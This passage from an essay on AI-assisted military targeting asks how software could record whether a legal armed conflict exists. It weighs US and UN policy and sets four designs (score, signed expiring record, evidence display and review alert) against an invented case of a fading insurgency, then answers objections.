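A review also happens too early to settle whether fighting with a particular group has reached the threshold. Lawyers assess what a tool does in general, often years before anyone uses it against that group. They could still ask whether the tool can store a finding that a conflict exists, and what it does without one.

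American policy on autonomy in weapons is similarly limited. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but in November Blycha and colleagues found no public sign that it had.

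According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change". It would bring tools such as Maven under the directive. But a requirement for human judgment does not specify what people must judge, so an officer could think hard about whether a boat was carrying drugs and never ask whether the United States was at war with its owners.

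In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on military AI by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of an AI system's life. This wording does not change the threshold, since the laws of war govern only armed conflicts. The reference to every stage is more useful, because engineers decide what a target record contains long before the first strike. But Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and as Sari and Evans point out, few rules of the laws of war deal directly with system design.

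### Four designs for a fading conflict

An invented case shows how different designs would handle the threshold. A government is fighting the River Column, an armed group in its northern province. In mid-January, its lawyers conclude that an armed conflict exists. Monthly clashes then fall from 40 in January to 30, 20, 10, 4 and 1 in June. In May, a third of the fighters leave to form their own band. In late June, the targeting software identifies a man as a member of that band.

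One quiet month has probably not ended the conflict with the River Column, but the band is harder to classify. Lawyers would have to decide whether it still belongs to the River Column, has become a party to a conflict in its own right, or is now just a gang.

The program computes a score by averaging the number of clashes per month, and it blocks strikes if the average is below 10. The average over the last three months is 5, so the operator sees "blocked", but over the last six months it is 17.5, and the operator would see "allowed". The result depends on the period the programmer chooses, as it depended on the choice of weights for the Ridge Front and the Harbour Network. The three-month version also treats a lull as the end of the conflict, and neither version assesses the band separately.

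**A signed record.** A senior legal adviser signs the finding in January, and it expires on 15 July. The cases in Somalia and the Caribbean suggest that it should contain at least:

- the question it answers, armed conflict or self-defence
- the group, the factions it covers and the area
- the legal theory, such as a conflict of the state's own or support for an ally
- the evidence of the group's organization, and a list of attacks by each side
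- the signature, the date and the expiry date.

In late June the operator sees that the finding is valid for another few weeks but does not cover the band. This works only if analysts have entered the split in the database. If the man is still listed under the River Column, the record will appear to cover him. The record also doesn't change as the number of clashes falls, so a strike on a member of the main group passes as easily in June as it did in January. After 15 July the software stops proposing targets based on membership until someone signs a new finding, because nobody has recently checked whether the conflict still exists.

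A display of evidence would give the operator a row for each of the courts' indicators. The rows would show that clashes have fallen from 40 a month to 1, that the last report on the River Column's discipline dates from March, and that nobody knows who commands the new band. This is the most faithful picture of the situation, but an operator with only a few minutes can't do much with it. It would be more useful to the lawyers.

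**An alert** would tell the operator when the legal finding is under review. When the lawyers sign the finding, they also list the changes that should make them reconsider it, such as a split in the group or a month with fewer than ten clashes. If both happen in May, an operator in late June sees that the finding has been under review for several weeks. The government has to decide in advance how a review affects strikes. It could suspend all targeting based on membership, or require a senior officer's approval. If a review has no effect on strikes, operators will learn to ignore the alert.

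| Design | Where it comes from | What the operator sees in late June |
|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Illustration; Deeks would leave the verdict to lawyers | "Blocked" or "allowed", depending on the averaging period |
| Signed record | Adapted from Blycha and colleagues, who propose signed orders that expire | "Valid until 15 July; does not cover the band" |
| Display of evidence | Illustration, using the Yugoslavia tribunal's indicators | Ten rows of mixed and partly outdated evidence |
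| Alert | Illustration; Blycha and colleagues would withdraw a system's authority after an unauthorized change to its model | "Finding under review since May" |

The signed record and the alert work best together, because the alert covers the months between signing and expiry, when the record alone would not change. The lawyers could use the display of evidence when they review the finding.

### Objections and replies

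The most obvious objection is that legal checks would slow targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington about the pace of AI targeting. Sari and Evans add that if people have to review every output by hand, targeting slows to human speed and the software has little point. But this objection applies to checks on individual targets. Lawyers need to assess a conflict only once every few months, and a program can compare a target with their finding almost instantly. The main delay would come when a new group appeared and lawyers had not yet made a finding. A government could allow a provisional finding that expired after a few days, and soldiers under attack could defend themselves without one.

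False precision is mainly a problem for the score. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* concludes that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. A number does make decisions more consistent, but somebody still has to choose it, as the two averaging periods show. Numbers do less harm in an alert. If the lawyers who chose ten clashes a month as their trigger were wrong about where the legal threshold lies, the worst result would be a review that came too early or too late.

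Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, which Blanchard and Bruun warn can turn a person into a passive approver. An operator who saw a green tick beside "armed conflict" might think that the strike was lawful, so the display should include a note that the finding is not an assessment of the particular target. An operator is right, though, to defer to a proper legal finding on whether the conflict exists, and Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on other people's expert work. The more serious risk is that a lawyer will renew the finding every six months without reading the evidence. The government could require fresh reasons each time and have a different lawyer write them.

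The software needs only the group, area, dates and signature, so it can work without the legal opinions that governments will want to keep secret. Blycha and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of the data behind each decision. A government could also store a fingerprint of its legal opinion, which would let a later inquiry confirm that nobody had altered or backdated it. Outsiders still could not judge the reasoning, so courts or legislators with security clearance would need access to the full text.

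The hardest objection to answer is that a government determined to strike will enter "yes" regardless of the facts. None of the four designs can prevent this, including the score, because the government controls its data and cut-off. The signed record would make a false entry harder to hide. On 1 September 2025, an official completing the record for Tren de Aragua would have had to list the gang's attacks on American forces. The official could have written "drug trafficking" and the strike would still have gone ahead, but any lawyer who read the entry later would have seen that it described no fighting.
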